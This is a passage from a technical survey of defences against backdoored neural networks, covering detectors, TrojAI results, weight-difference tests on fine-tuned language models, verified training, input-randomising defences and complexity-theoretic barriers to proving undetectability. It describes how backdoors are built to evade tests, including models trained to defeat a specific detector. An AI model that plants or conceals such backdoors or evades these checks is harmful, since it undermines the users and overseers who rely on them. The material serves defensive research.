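Neural Cleanse, the search for unusually small triggers that Choudhary and colleagues also tried, detected none of the 16 backdoors. A backdoor counted as detected only if the method identified the correct target class for at least half of the ten seeds, so four correct seeds would not have counted as a detection. Neural Cleanse looks for one change that sends images of every class to the same target, whereas this attack was built for a single source class.

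SmoothInv, which reconstructs a possible trigger from the model's behaviour, produced changes that led to the target class and others that led to different classes, so its results didn't identify the class the attacker had chosen. This is consistent with the high success rates on clean models.

The remaining defences try to disable the backdoor. Their results are more mixed than the paper's claim that none succeeded without making the model unusable. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights. For the lymphocyte pair in ResNet-18, it reduced the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% on the clean model, while accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. For the erythroblast pair, it reduced the success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% on the clean model, and lowered accuracy by about one point. For several other pairs, it had almost no effect.

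Two published detectors failed on these models in the experiments. Both look for triggers, and neither uses $\theta$ or $v$, which the tester in the conjecture is supposed to know, so their failure is little evidence about whether that tester would fail. Eggen and colleagues argue that earlier work usually establishes undetectability through the same kind of trial, and that a formal proof would have limited practical value because defences that act on the weights already fail. But the reported trials don't include the direct test, which is to measure the variance along $v$ in clean and tampered layers.

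The paper acknowledges that it has no proof of white-box undetectability and that it tested only image classifiers. It also says that the difficulty of the test depends on $\theta$, $m$ and $d$, but that it can't give a suitable range for any of them beyond the advice to keep $\theta$ small.

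## Testing with more information, and removal without testing

The conjecture of Eggen and colleagues is about a customer who has one model and no clean ones to compare it with. Many testers have more information, which may include labelled examples of clean and tampered models, other models fine-tuned from the same source, or the records of the training run. Each of these changes the test.

### Learning a detector from examples

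A tester with many clean and many backdoored models doesn't need a formula for either distribution, because a classifier can learn to tell the models apart. TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, tried this in a series of competitive rounds. Reese and colleagues describe how models with and without backdoors were trained for each round and divided into three sets. The evaluators published the first set for teams to learn from and kept the second on a protected server, where teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. They used the third to check whether a team had gradually tuned its detector to the second. In later rounds they published fewer models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

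One team reduced each model's weights to summary statistics, such as means, norms and singular values, and trained a standard classifier on them. Another team applied logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the 1,000 most informative weights. The programme came to score detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

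The results tables for weight analysis don't list false positives or misses, but an AUC puts a limit on them. With an AUC of 0.75, some threshold has an advantage of at least 0.29, and with an AUC of 0.99 this rises to at least 0.86. The table gives the AUCs for four rounds that both teams entered.

| Task of the models | Summary statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
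| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

On the object detection models, the linear classifier did barely better than chance, but a different detector distinguished the backdoored models from the clean ones well. One method's failure is therefore poor evidence that a set of backdoors is hard to detect.

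Results also varied between similar tasks. The summary statistics gave an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds of malware classifiers but only 0.72 in a third. In the third round, the detector's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

A linear classifier is also affected by the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network computes. Models fine-tuned from one source mostly keep its order, but models trained from different random starts have no common order, so the same position in two weight matrices can hold unrelated numbers. On small networks trained from scratch, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs. Sorting the weights in each layer by value before classifying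 raised these to 0.87 and 0.90. On fine-tuned networks, sorting discarded useful information and lowered one AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

How well a learned detector works on an unfamiliar attack depends on how much the attack differs from those it was trained on. In an experiment with 400 small clothing classifiers, some had a checkerboard trigger and others a watermark. The linear classifier, using sorted weights, detected backdoors with an AUC of up to 0.99 even when it was trained on one trigger and tested on the other.

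Transferring detectors between competition rounds was harder. The evaluators ran the detectors submitted to each of three image classification rounds, whatever their method, on the models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's later detectors did work on models from earlier rounds, but the team had already worked on those models.

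Larger models were also harder to test. Reese and colleagues warn that this trend has more than one possible cause, because a larger model also yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a study of small add-on weights for language models in which the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

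A third TrojAI team used a test that resembles the row comparison suggested earlier for the merged layer of Eggen and colleagues. The test adds up the weights in each row of the output layer and checks whether one total is an outlier. If a trigger sends images of every class to one target, the target's row has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, so positive weights accumulate there. The test can run on a single model, but the natural variation between rows differs between architectures, so choosing a good threshold still requires a collection of clean and tampered models.

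### Learning only what clean weights look like

A tester who has no tampered models can estimate the distribution of clean models and flag any model that is improbable under it. Unnervik and Marcel (2022) did this for face recognition in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*. They fine-tuned 30 clean networks and 22 backdoored ones from the same published weights, changing only the last layers. The layer they examined has 1,792 vectors of 512 weights each.

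They took the vectors from 18 of the clean networks, compressed them, and fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. The best fit had 1,792 clusters, the same as the number of vectors in the layer. This suggests each vector ends up in nearly the same place in every honest run. A network's score was the probability of its weights under the mixture, and it perfectly separated the 12 remaining clean networks from the 22 backdoored ones.

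The experiment was an early demonstration that a tester can sometimes learn a clean distribution that nobody can write down. The conditions were favourable, because the tester had the clean training data and knew which layer to examine, and the shared starting point kept the honest networks close together. The test included only 12 clean networks, so even a threshold that passed them all could have an actual false positive rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

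### Comparing a model with its relatives

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. TrojAI's evaluators found that this made detection much easier, so they trained models from scratch whenever they could to keep the problem challenging.

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for a word fragment, or token, that a suspect model has learned to treat specially. The auditor needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as a reference. The steps are as follows:

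1. Run the trusted base model to find the typical vector $x_k$ that an early layer receives when the model reads token $k$.
2. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's to get the change $\Delta W$, and compute the length $\sigma(k)=\|\Delta W x_k\|$, averaged over the matrices that read the layer's input. A large value means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.
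3. Compute the same lengths for pairs of clean models. If their mean for token $k$ is $\mu(k)$ and their standard deviation is $s(k)$, the token's score is
$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$
4. Take the highest score over all tokens and early layers, and flag the model if it exceeds the highest score from clean models kept aside for this purpose.

The third step is essential because every fine-tune of the same base amplifies largely the same tokens. The raw lengths from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The experimenter compared the raw length with the standardised score in three cases. The standardised score identified part of the trigger in all three, and the raw length in none of them.

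In a run with 50 suspects, the method flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of the six clean models, the two trained with the lower learning rate mentioned earlier. When each model's weight changes were first rescaled to the typical size for a clean model, the method flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoored one.

Both halves of this result rest on little evidence. The 50 suspects came from four trigger phrases, each with two random seeds and several ways of hiding the backdoor, so they are far from 50 independent trials. Zero false positives out of six is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 39%.

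The gap between backdoored and clean models also narrowed on other architectures. On SmolLM2, the model used to develop the method, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. The range was 1.96 to 6.95 on GPT-2 and 1.34 to 4.52 on Qwen, where the threshold came from a single held-out clean model. A threshold set this way has an expected false positive rate of one half, because another clean model from the same distribution is as likely to score above it as below it. The margins suggest that backdoored Qwen models score higher than clean ones, but a usable threshold would need many more clean models.

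All the models in these counts had at most half a billion parameters and learned a single artificial task about capital cities. The method also has a serious weakness against an attacker who knows how it works. When the experimenter trained two backdoored models to keep this statistic low, the method no longer identified either trigger, though both backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged.

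### Original weights, seeds and training records

If a supplier claims to deliver an exact copy of a published model, the test is trivial. The tester compares the two files, and any difference disproves the claim. A match shows that nobody changed the model after publication, but the published original might contain a backdoor.

The comparison is less decisive when the supplier says it changed the model for a legitimate reason. The tester can then compute the change exactly but still has to decide whether it includes a backdoor. In the single-layer construction of Choudhary and colleagues, for example, deciding this is as hard as sparse PCA detection.

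With the training data, the code and the random seed, the tester can repeat the training and compare the result with the delivered weights. This takes as much computation as the original training. Saved intermediate weights would allow spot checks, but a few checks can easily miss a brief deviation. If a supplier saved the weights at the end of each of 1,000 stages and cheated in one of them, a tester who repeated 20 stages at random would have a 2% chance of catching it.

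Rounding is another obstacle because it makes the final weights vary even when every seed is fixed. Unless both parties use software that prevents this, the tester has to accept some difference in the weights, and a backdoor might change them by no more than that.

Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker may have chosen the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their white-box backdoors stay undetectable when the attacker reveals all the randomness used in training. The attacker ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so rerunning it with the same random numbers reproduces the backdoored model exactly. The tester therefore needs to know where the random numbers came from. Requiring them to come from a published generator and a short seed would help, because the attacker could then only try different seeds, not choose the numbers freely.

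Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger remedy, in which the supplier gives a formal proof that it executed the training algorithm correctly. The customer can check the proof quickly and will almost certainly reject a false one. The proof must also cover the randomness, and they give three ways to secure it:

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it drew them correctly.
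- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a typical protocol of the last kind, each server commits to a secret number before seeing the others' numbers, and the servers then combine all the numbers. The combination is random if at least one of the numbers is truly random.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that verification suits only a customer who has chosen the algorithm and just needs computing power. A customer who also pays for expertise lets the supplier decide how to train, so there is no agreed algorithm to check against. Verified training also doesn't help if the agreed data contain poisoned examples, since honest training on those data would plant the backdoor.

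### Ordinary and specially built backdoors

A hardness result shows that one particular attacker can produce models that fast tests can't distinguish from clean ones. The successful detectors in TrojAI and the fine-tuning study were tested on models from other attackers, who mostly planted backdoors by training on poisoned examples. Such training can leave traces in the weights, and the resulting distribution need not match the clean one. Success on these models is therefore not evidence that a detector would work on the random Fourier network, where the attacker draws the weights from a distribution designed to look clean.

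Labelled examples don't help with that network either, because the definition of undetectability already covers testers who can generate their own. Even unlimited examples and computing power wouldn't help where the theorem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* applies.

By the same reasoning, an attacker who poisons a training set can't rely on the hardness of sparse PCA or lattice problems to prevent detection. The reductions apply only to models whose weights follow the distributions in the proofs, and planting a stop-sign backdoor through poisoned data doesn't produce those distributions.

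*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the two kinds of attack differ in principle. Every backdoor contains a rule for deciding whether an input carries the trigger. When the attacker only labels training examples, the network must learn this rule from those examples. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too.

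A backdoor wouldn't work if it relied on a secret-key rule designed so that no fast algorithm can predict it from examples. Training is itself a fast algorithm that sees only examples, so it would fail to learn the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule as hard as a relative of the LWE problem, both stayed at chance.

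The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to obtain. It applies only when the attacker introduces the rule through the labels. An attacker who also controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly can insert a secret that no training procedure would have learned, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

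### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may not need to test a model for a backdoor if some treatment makes any model safe, whether or not someone has tampered with it. The obvious treatment is a little more training on clean data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the triggers in 17 backdoored models still worked 99% of the time after one pass of this training. Restoring every weight that the detector examines to its original value left them working 97% of the time, so the weight changes that reveal a backdoor needn't be the ones that make it work. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training with gradient descent, the standard method.

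TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the share of the trigger's success that a treatment eliminated by the share of the model's ability that it preserved. The best score Reese and colleagues show for language models is about 0.52 out of 1, and they call complete removal an unsolved problem.

A customer can also leave the weights alone and add random noise to each input before running the model, in the hope of masking the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence, which requires the customer to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the trigger larger, and enough noise to mask a large trigger may also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

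*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a defence of this general kind provably works. The conditions concern the task rather than the model, which matters because the attacker can choose the model but not the correct answers.

The simplest case is a task whose correct answer is a linear function $f(x)=a\cdot x$, such as a price that adds a fixed amount per square metre and per room. Instead of submitting $x$, the customer picks a random vector $r$, submits $r$ and $x+r$ separately, and subtracts the two answers. If both answers are correct, the result is

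$$f(x+r)-f(r)=f(x).$$

The model never receives $x$ itself, so a trigger in $x$ has no special effect. It receives only two inputs that look random, provided that $r$ varies much more widely than $x$. If the model is wrong on 5% of such inputs, a pair of answers contains an error at most about 10% of the time. If the customer repeats the procedure with 25 independent pairs and takes the median, the result is wrong only if at least 13 pairs contain an error, which happens about one time in six million. The attacker can't prepare for the random vectors because the customer draws them after receiving the model.

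The same idea works for polynomials. The customer submits several points on a random line through $x$ and uses the answers to compute the value at $x$. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* calls this local mitigation. Local mitigation gives the right answer with high probability for each input the customer cares about, as long as the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function.

The paper also describes global mitigation, which takes more computation but removes every backdoor at once. Global mitigation requires the correct answers to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning a sum of simple repeating patterns that each make a sizeable contribution. Both methods only need to query the model, so they work whether or not anyone could detect a backdoor in its weights.

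These conditions are restrictive. A customer who knows that the answers are linear could fit a linear model to fresh data instead, so the method is useful mainly when reliable data are scarce and the customer can query the suspect model without limit. Nobody knows a comparable structure for recognising street signs or answering questions. For example, adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign produces an image with no correct label to subtract.

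### Catching the trigger at run time

A defender can also use a model that may contain a backdoor and try to block the trigger when it appears in a prompt. This is easy if the defender already knows part of the trigger. In the fine-tuning study, deleting the recovered token from prompts reduced the average success rate of six backdoors from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who doesn't know the trigger. In their game, an attacker starts with a function $f$ from an agreed class. A trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, and the attacker must produce another function $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ on the trigger and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender sees $f^*$ and one input, and must decide whether the input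 is the trigger or an ordinary one.

A defender who can learn functions of this class from examples has a simple strategy:

1. Draw some random inputs and label them with $f^*$.
2. Train a new function $g$ on these examples.
3. When an input arrives, flag it if $g$ and $f^*$ disagree.

Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to learn such a function with 1% error, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The chance that any of the 1,000 labels differs from the original $f$ is at most 0.1%, so $g$ is almost certainly a good copy of $f$, unaffected by the backdoor. The trigger is a random input that had no influence on $g$, so $g$ gives the original answer there about 99% of the time, which lets the defender detect the change. The defender misses the trigger at most about 1.1% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms. This argument would fail if the attacker could choose the trigger, because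 they could pick an input that $g$ was likely to get wrong.

When computing power is unlimited, the defender's best success rate depends mainly on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. The best success rate is about $1 - Cd\varepsilon$ for some constant $C$, so defence works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

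When computing power is limited, any class that a fast algorithm can learn also has a fast defence, but some classes with a fast defence are not known to be easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. When every input is equally likely, the defender only has to check how rare the input's path through the tree is.

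To see why, suppose that a fraction $p$ of inputs follow the trigger's path in the original tree and a fraction $q$ follow its path in the tampered one. Each path fixes a few bits of the input, so at least a fraction $pq$ of inputs follow both paths. The two trees disagree on all of those inputs, so $pq$ is at most $\varepsilon$. A random trigger usually follows a fairly common path in the original tree, so its path in the tampered tree must then be very rare. For example, if the trees have 1,000 possible endpoints and $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, then for at least 99% of random triggers $p$ is at least $10^{-5}$, so $q$ is at most $10^{-7}$. At most 0.01% of ordinary inputs follow paths that rare in the tampered tree.

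Neural networks in general have no such guarantee. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the strong form of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues rely on exists, no fast defence works for the class of all programs of moderate size, even though the trigger is random and the defender can read the whole program. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also don't fit the game directly, because their attacker can turn any input into a triggered one, whereas the game draws the trigger at random.

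## Why these conjectures are hard to prove or refute

The guarantee for the frozen Gaussian layer needs no unproven assumption about how hard detection is, because the clean and tampered distributions are almost the same. The other white-box guarantees allow the distributions to differ and hold only if no fast test can tell them apart, which nobody has proved in any of these cases.

### A proof would show that P and NP differ

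P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class for which a fast algorithm can at least check a proposed solution. For example, if someone claims that a graph contains a clique of 30 vertices and lists them, an algorithm can quickly check that every pair is connected. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, but nobody has proved it.

A tester can quickly check a proposed sparse direction in a random ReLU network by measuring the variance along it. So if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide, as the exhaustive search does, whether a layer has any sparse direction with unusually high variance. A proof that no fast test can detect such directions would therefore prove that P and NP differ. The same is true of the Fourier network, because a tester needs only a few neurons to check a proposed secret.

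The argument extends to trained networks, even though nobody can write down their distribution. Training turns random bits into weights, so the probability of given weights is the fraction of random strings that produce them. If P equalled NP, fast algorithms could estimate this fraction for honest training and for tampering, and comparing the two estimates would be close to the best possible test. An unconditional proof of the conjecture for trained networks would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, unless honest and tampered weights have nearly identical distributions.

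### Barriers to starting from an NP-complete problem

The next best result would be a proof that detection is hard if P and NP differ. The proof would need a reduction from an NP-complete problem, such as deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The reduction would have to solve every formula, including the hardest, using a test that works only on random networks.

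Some problems have a reduction like this to themselves. In the defence for linear tasks described earlier, the customer recovers $f(x)$ from $f(r)$ and $f(x+r)$, so anyone who can compute $f$ on most random inputs can compute it on every input. In such a random self-reduction, the distribution of each question depends only on the length of $x$. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* that no NP-complete problem has a random self-reduction that fixes all its questions in advance (a non-adaptive one), unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes that starts with P and NP, and most theorists believe that its levels are all different.

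Their proof uses such a reduction to convince a sceptic that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Nobody knows short proofs for such claims in general. Suppose each run of the reduction produces ten questions, each about whether another formula has a satisfying assignment. The sceptic runs it 9,000 times and sends all the questions to an untrusted prover, who must support every "yes" with a satisfying assignment. The prover can therefore lie only by answering "no" about a formula that has one.

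If the original formula does have a satisfying assignment, the prover has to lie in practically every run, so at least one of the ten questions gets about 900 or more lies. The sceptic knows in advance how many "yes" answers to expect for each question, and rejects if any count is 600 or more too low. Chance variation has a standard deviation of at most 47, so it is too small to make up the difference of about 300.

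Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, removed the condition on how the questions are distributed, so a reduction may send the solver some questions unusually often. A solver that is right on most random instances could be wrong on exactly those questions, so a valid reduction has to work even if the solver answers "no" to all of them. Their theorem covers random instances from any distribution that a fast algorithm can sample, including those of spiked layers and the Fourier weights. According to *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013), the theorem applies even if the reduction needs a solver whose error rate is below $1/n^c$, for any fixed $c$.

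The barrier leaves several routes open. A reduction could be adaptive, with each question based on the earlier answers, and Bogdanov and Trevisan note that several of the reductions from lattice problems to cryptography are adaptive. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey, adds that a reduction could use the solver's code as well as its answers. The barrier also applies only to reductions that start from NP-complete problems. The lattice problems behind the Fourier backdoor are probably not NP-complete, because short proofs exist for both their "yes" and their "no" answers. The barrier rules out only one method of proof, so it is not evidence that backdoors are easy to detect.

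Theorists therefore usually start from a problem they already assume is hard on random instances, such as planted clique. But turning one kind of random instance into another is difficult even for closely related problems. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that random formulas have no satisfying assignment. Nobody has reduced this task for large random formulas with four variables per clause to the same task with three, although the reduction is a textbook exercise for arbitrary formulas.

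### No description of trained weights

A reduction to trained networks would have to produce weights with the same distribution as trained weights, and Choudhary and colleagues note that nobody knows this distribution in closed form. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* says that a formal proof would probably need an analytical description of trained weights, and that finding one is an open problem.

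Sampling clean weights by training more networks isn't enough for a reduction. The reduction receives Gaussian vectors that may contain a spike, and must build them into a network without being given the spike's direction or whether there is one. It could add the vectors to a trained network, as in the proof of Choudhary and colleagues, but even the clean outputs would then contain noise that ordinary training doesn't leave. Applying the attacker's transformation to the trained weights would avoid the noise, but that requires the spike's direction.

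Sparse PCA is the wrong starting problem for a hardness proof about the attack of Eggen and colleagues, because their tester has an estimate of the direction. A proof would have to start from a problem that stays hard when the direction is known, and nobody has proposed one.

### Fast algorithms that low-degree tests miss

Without a proof of intractability, researchers often rely on proven lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm, especially low-degree tests. These bounds don't rule out other fast algorithms, and such algorithms can solve several problems on which low-degree tests fail.

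The oldest example uses equations about bits. Someone picks 100 secret bits and publishes 200 equations, each giving a random subset of the bits and whether their sum is odd or even. In the alternative case, coin tosses decide each "odd" or "even". Any small set of equations looks the same in both cases, so low-degree tests have no advantage. But Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds whether some choice of bits satisfies all 200 equations. This distinguishes the two cases, because with coin tosses such a choice would exist less than once in $10^{30}$ trials.

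Gaussian elimination fails when some of the answers are wrong. With 1,000 secret bits and 10% of the answers wrong, a random set of 1,000 equations is error-free about once in $10^{46}$ tries.

Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna found a similar exception for hidden directions, using the lattice algorithm LLL. Take 101 samples in 100 dimensions that are Gaussian in every direction except one, along which each sample is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Linear algebra gives numbers $c_i$ for which the weighted sum of the samples is zero. Projecting this sum onto the hidden direction gives

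$$\sum_i c_i\varepsilon_i=0,\qquad \varepsilon_i=\pm1,$$

and LLL can recover the signs $\varepsilon_i$ from the numbers $c_i$ if it has enough digits to work with. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sign patterns, however, and some of them bring the sum extremely close to zero by chance. Noise in roughly the thirtieth decimal place is enough to hide the right one. The same method would break the Fourier backdoor if every $g_i\cdot s$ were exactly a half-integer, so the small noise $\beta$ is essential to the attacker.

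### The low-degree conjecture and its counterexamples

Samuel Hopkins proposed in his 2018 thesis that low-degree tests predict what polynomial-time tests can do in problems with noise and symmetry. Requiring noise excludes fragile methods such as Gaussian elimination and LLL. In the version for graphs, the clean graph is random, relabelling the vertices doesn't change the tampered distribution, and noise then replaces a fixed fraction of the edges with coin tosses. Suppose that, for every polynomial of degree slightly above $\log n$, the averages on clean and tampered graphs differ by at most a bounded number of standard deviations. The conjecture was that no polynomial-time test could then have error rates that both tend to zero.

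Holmgren and Wein showed that the symmetry condition is necessary, using error-correcting codes, which store a message in a longer string so that a decoder can recover it after some bits change. In suitable codes, any small set of bits from a random codeword looks like coin tosses, so low-degree tests fail. But a decoder can be used to distinguish a slightly corrupted codeword from a random string, which is usually far from every codeword. The decoder depends on the order of the bits, so this example lacks the required symmetry and doesn't contradict the conjecture.

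*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample that has the symmetry. Its graph contains the values of a polynomial in about $\log n$ rows of its matrix, and shuffling the vertices hides which rows these are. An algorithm can try every choice of rows and decode each one in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps in total. Under the general form of the conjecture, which matches higher degrees with longer running times, the problem should have taken nearly exponential time. Buhai and colleagues note that researchers had until then treated the lack of counterexamples as an argument for the conjecture.

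The version for polynomial-time tests survived until 2026. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructs graphs in which every set of up to about $(\log n)^{r-1}$ edges looks exactly like coin tosses, where $r$ can be any fixed whole number from 3 upwards. A test can still recognise them in about $n^2$ steps, which is no more than it takes to read the graph:

1. Pick about $\log n$ vertices as reference points.
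2. For each of $\sqrt n$ other vertices, list which reference points it is joined to.
3. Extend every list with products of its entries.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended lists are linearly independent.

In a random graph, the lists are almost always independent. In the constructed graph, the entries come from low-degree polynomials, so their products fit into a smaller space and the lists become dependent. The test still works under noise because the lists are short. If noise replaces 1% of the edges, a 40-entry list has a 67% chance of staying unchanged, and enough intact lists remain to reveal the dependence. Mao extends the example to Gaussian data.

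*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another exception, a problem about noisy equations without the symmetry. The low-degree method suggests that these instances take exponential time, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves them. Cryptographers still use this general kind of evidence. Ghosal and colleagues support their assumption about noisy equations with lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares algorithms. They call the sum-of-squares bounds strong evidence, but acknowledge that these bounds concern proving that equations have no good solution, rather than telling two distributions apart.

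### Do the counterexamples affect sparse PCA?

None of these algorithms detects a weak sparse spike. Gaussian elimination and LLL need relations that hold exactly or almost exactly, but a spike just changes a variance, and extra noise only weakens it slightly. The examples from Buhai and colleagues and from Mao rely on hidden polynomials, and nobody has found comparable structure in a spike. These algorithms also don't affect the reductions from planted clique, because those reductions don't use the low-degree conjecture.

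The counterexamples weaken the step from "low-degree tests fail" to "all fast tests fail". Buhai and colleagues list sparse PCA among the problems that meet the conjecture's conditions, but Mao's graphs meet them too, so meeting them does not guarantee that this step holds. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but leaves open how to state such a condition. Buhai and colleagues had already given a polynomial-time counterexample for rectangular data, whose rows and columns represent different things, such as a layer's neurons and inputs.

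Even the original conjecture would have given the attacker limited protection. It covered only tests whose error rates tend to zero, but a backdoor is detectable if some fast test keeps a constant advantage of, say, 0.2.

Hsieh and colleagues have begun to work out what low-degree bounds strictly imply. One example is a version of sparse PCA in which a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix of noise hides a spike with $n^{0.4}$ non-zero coordinates and strength $n^{0.3}$. A search with unlimited computing time needs a strength of only about $n^{0.2}$, whereas known fast algorithms need about $n^{0.4}$. By their theorem, the low-degree bound implies that the total for any one fixed pattern, such as a triangle, has nearly the same distribution with and without the spike. The theorem doesn't yet cover patterns whose size grows like $\log n$, which it would need to do to rule out tests based on eigenvalues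 in the same way.

For trained networks, low-degree bounds would be even weaker evidence, because the low-degree conjecture assumes that the entries of the clean data are independent. Buhai and colleagues constructed two distributions over matrices with dependent entries that low-degree tests can't tell apart. Computing the largest eigenvalue is enough to distinguish them easily, even with noise. Trained weights are also dependent, so a proof that low-degree tests fail on them would not rule out that a test this simple could succeed.

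### What would refute a conjecture?

A single algorithm could refute the planted clique conjecture, but it would have to keep working as the graph grows. Improving the constant in front of $\sqrt N$, as Kunisky and Mao did, isn't enough. Likewise, detecting a spike in a layer with 512 inputs may make a theorem about the limit of infinite width irrelevant to that layer, but only a method that works at all large sizes can refute the theorem's assumption.

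The conjecture of Eggen and colleagues is harder to refute because it claims only that some settings exist at which no practical test is useful. A detector that succeeds at $\theta=0.1$ might still fail at $\theta=0.05$, and one that succeeds at both might fail at other layer sizes. The conjecture also sets no numerical limits for "practical" or "useful". If a detector needed a week on a large cluster and had an advantage of 0.15, readers could reasonably disagree about whether it refuted the conjecture.

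The clean distribution $\mu(0,S)$ is also unspecified, so nobody can be sure they are sampling from the right one. If someone trained 100 clean models and showed that a detector classified them all as clean, a defender of the conjecture could reply that other honest training recipes produce different weights. That reply might be right. One detector flagged two clean language models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate.

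Eggen and colleagues restrict the conjecture to customers who can't train clean models, but this restriction is hard to maintain because customers can use a test developed by others. Someone with more resources could train a few hundred clean models, find a good threshold, and publish it in a free detector. If "no practical test" means that no such detector exists, the customer's lack of resources doesn't support the conjecture.

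### Assumptions that a public contest can expose

Cryptographers use public challenges to make disputes over assumptions easier to settle. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, classifies assumptions by how hard it would be to expose a false one this way. In a simple case, factoring, an organiser publishes the product of two large random primes, and anyone can check a claimed solution with one multiplication.

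An organiser could also run a contest for sparse PCA detection. They would generate 1,000 layers, tossing a coin to decide whether each is clean or spiked, and publish the layers but not the coin tosses. Entrants would submit a guess for each layer. Random guessing gets about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, while a test with an advantage of 0.1 averages 550. The organiser would have to set the winning score above what simple tests achieve, because summing the squared weights already does slightly better than guessing.

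Naor considers a security proof interesting if it bases a requirement that seems hard to falsify on an assumption that is easy to falsify. The proof for the Fourier backdoor similarly replaces a claim about every fast test, on networks trained on any data, with an assumption about LWE, which cryptographers try to break for reasons unrelated to neural networks. But the conjecture for trained networks is itself the security claim, so anyone who wants to refute it has to attack the backdoor directly.

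### A testable version for trained networks

A contest could refute a version of the conjecture only if that version specified each of the missing details. The choices below follow Eggen and colleagues' published experiments where possible. The limits on computation and advantage are arbitrary, but any definite numbers would work.

| Detail | Choice |
|---|---|
| Clean models | ResNet-18 with the extra $512\times512$ layer, starting from weights pre-trained on the ImageNet photographs; five passes over the blood cell images with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001; extra layer then merged; a new seed for each model |
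| Tampered models | The same, but with the published transformation applied before merging, at $\theta=0.1$, for basophil to eosinophil |
| Strength of the backdoor | The trigger succeeds at least 50 percentage points more often on tampered models than on clean ones |
| Tester's knowledge | Everything except the seeds, including the code for both procedures, $\theta$, the two classes and labelled images |
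| Computation | 1,000 hours on one graphics processor to develop the test, then one hour per model |
| Claim | No test within these limits has an advantage above 0.2 |

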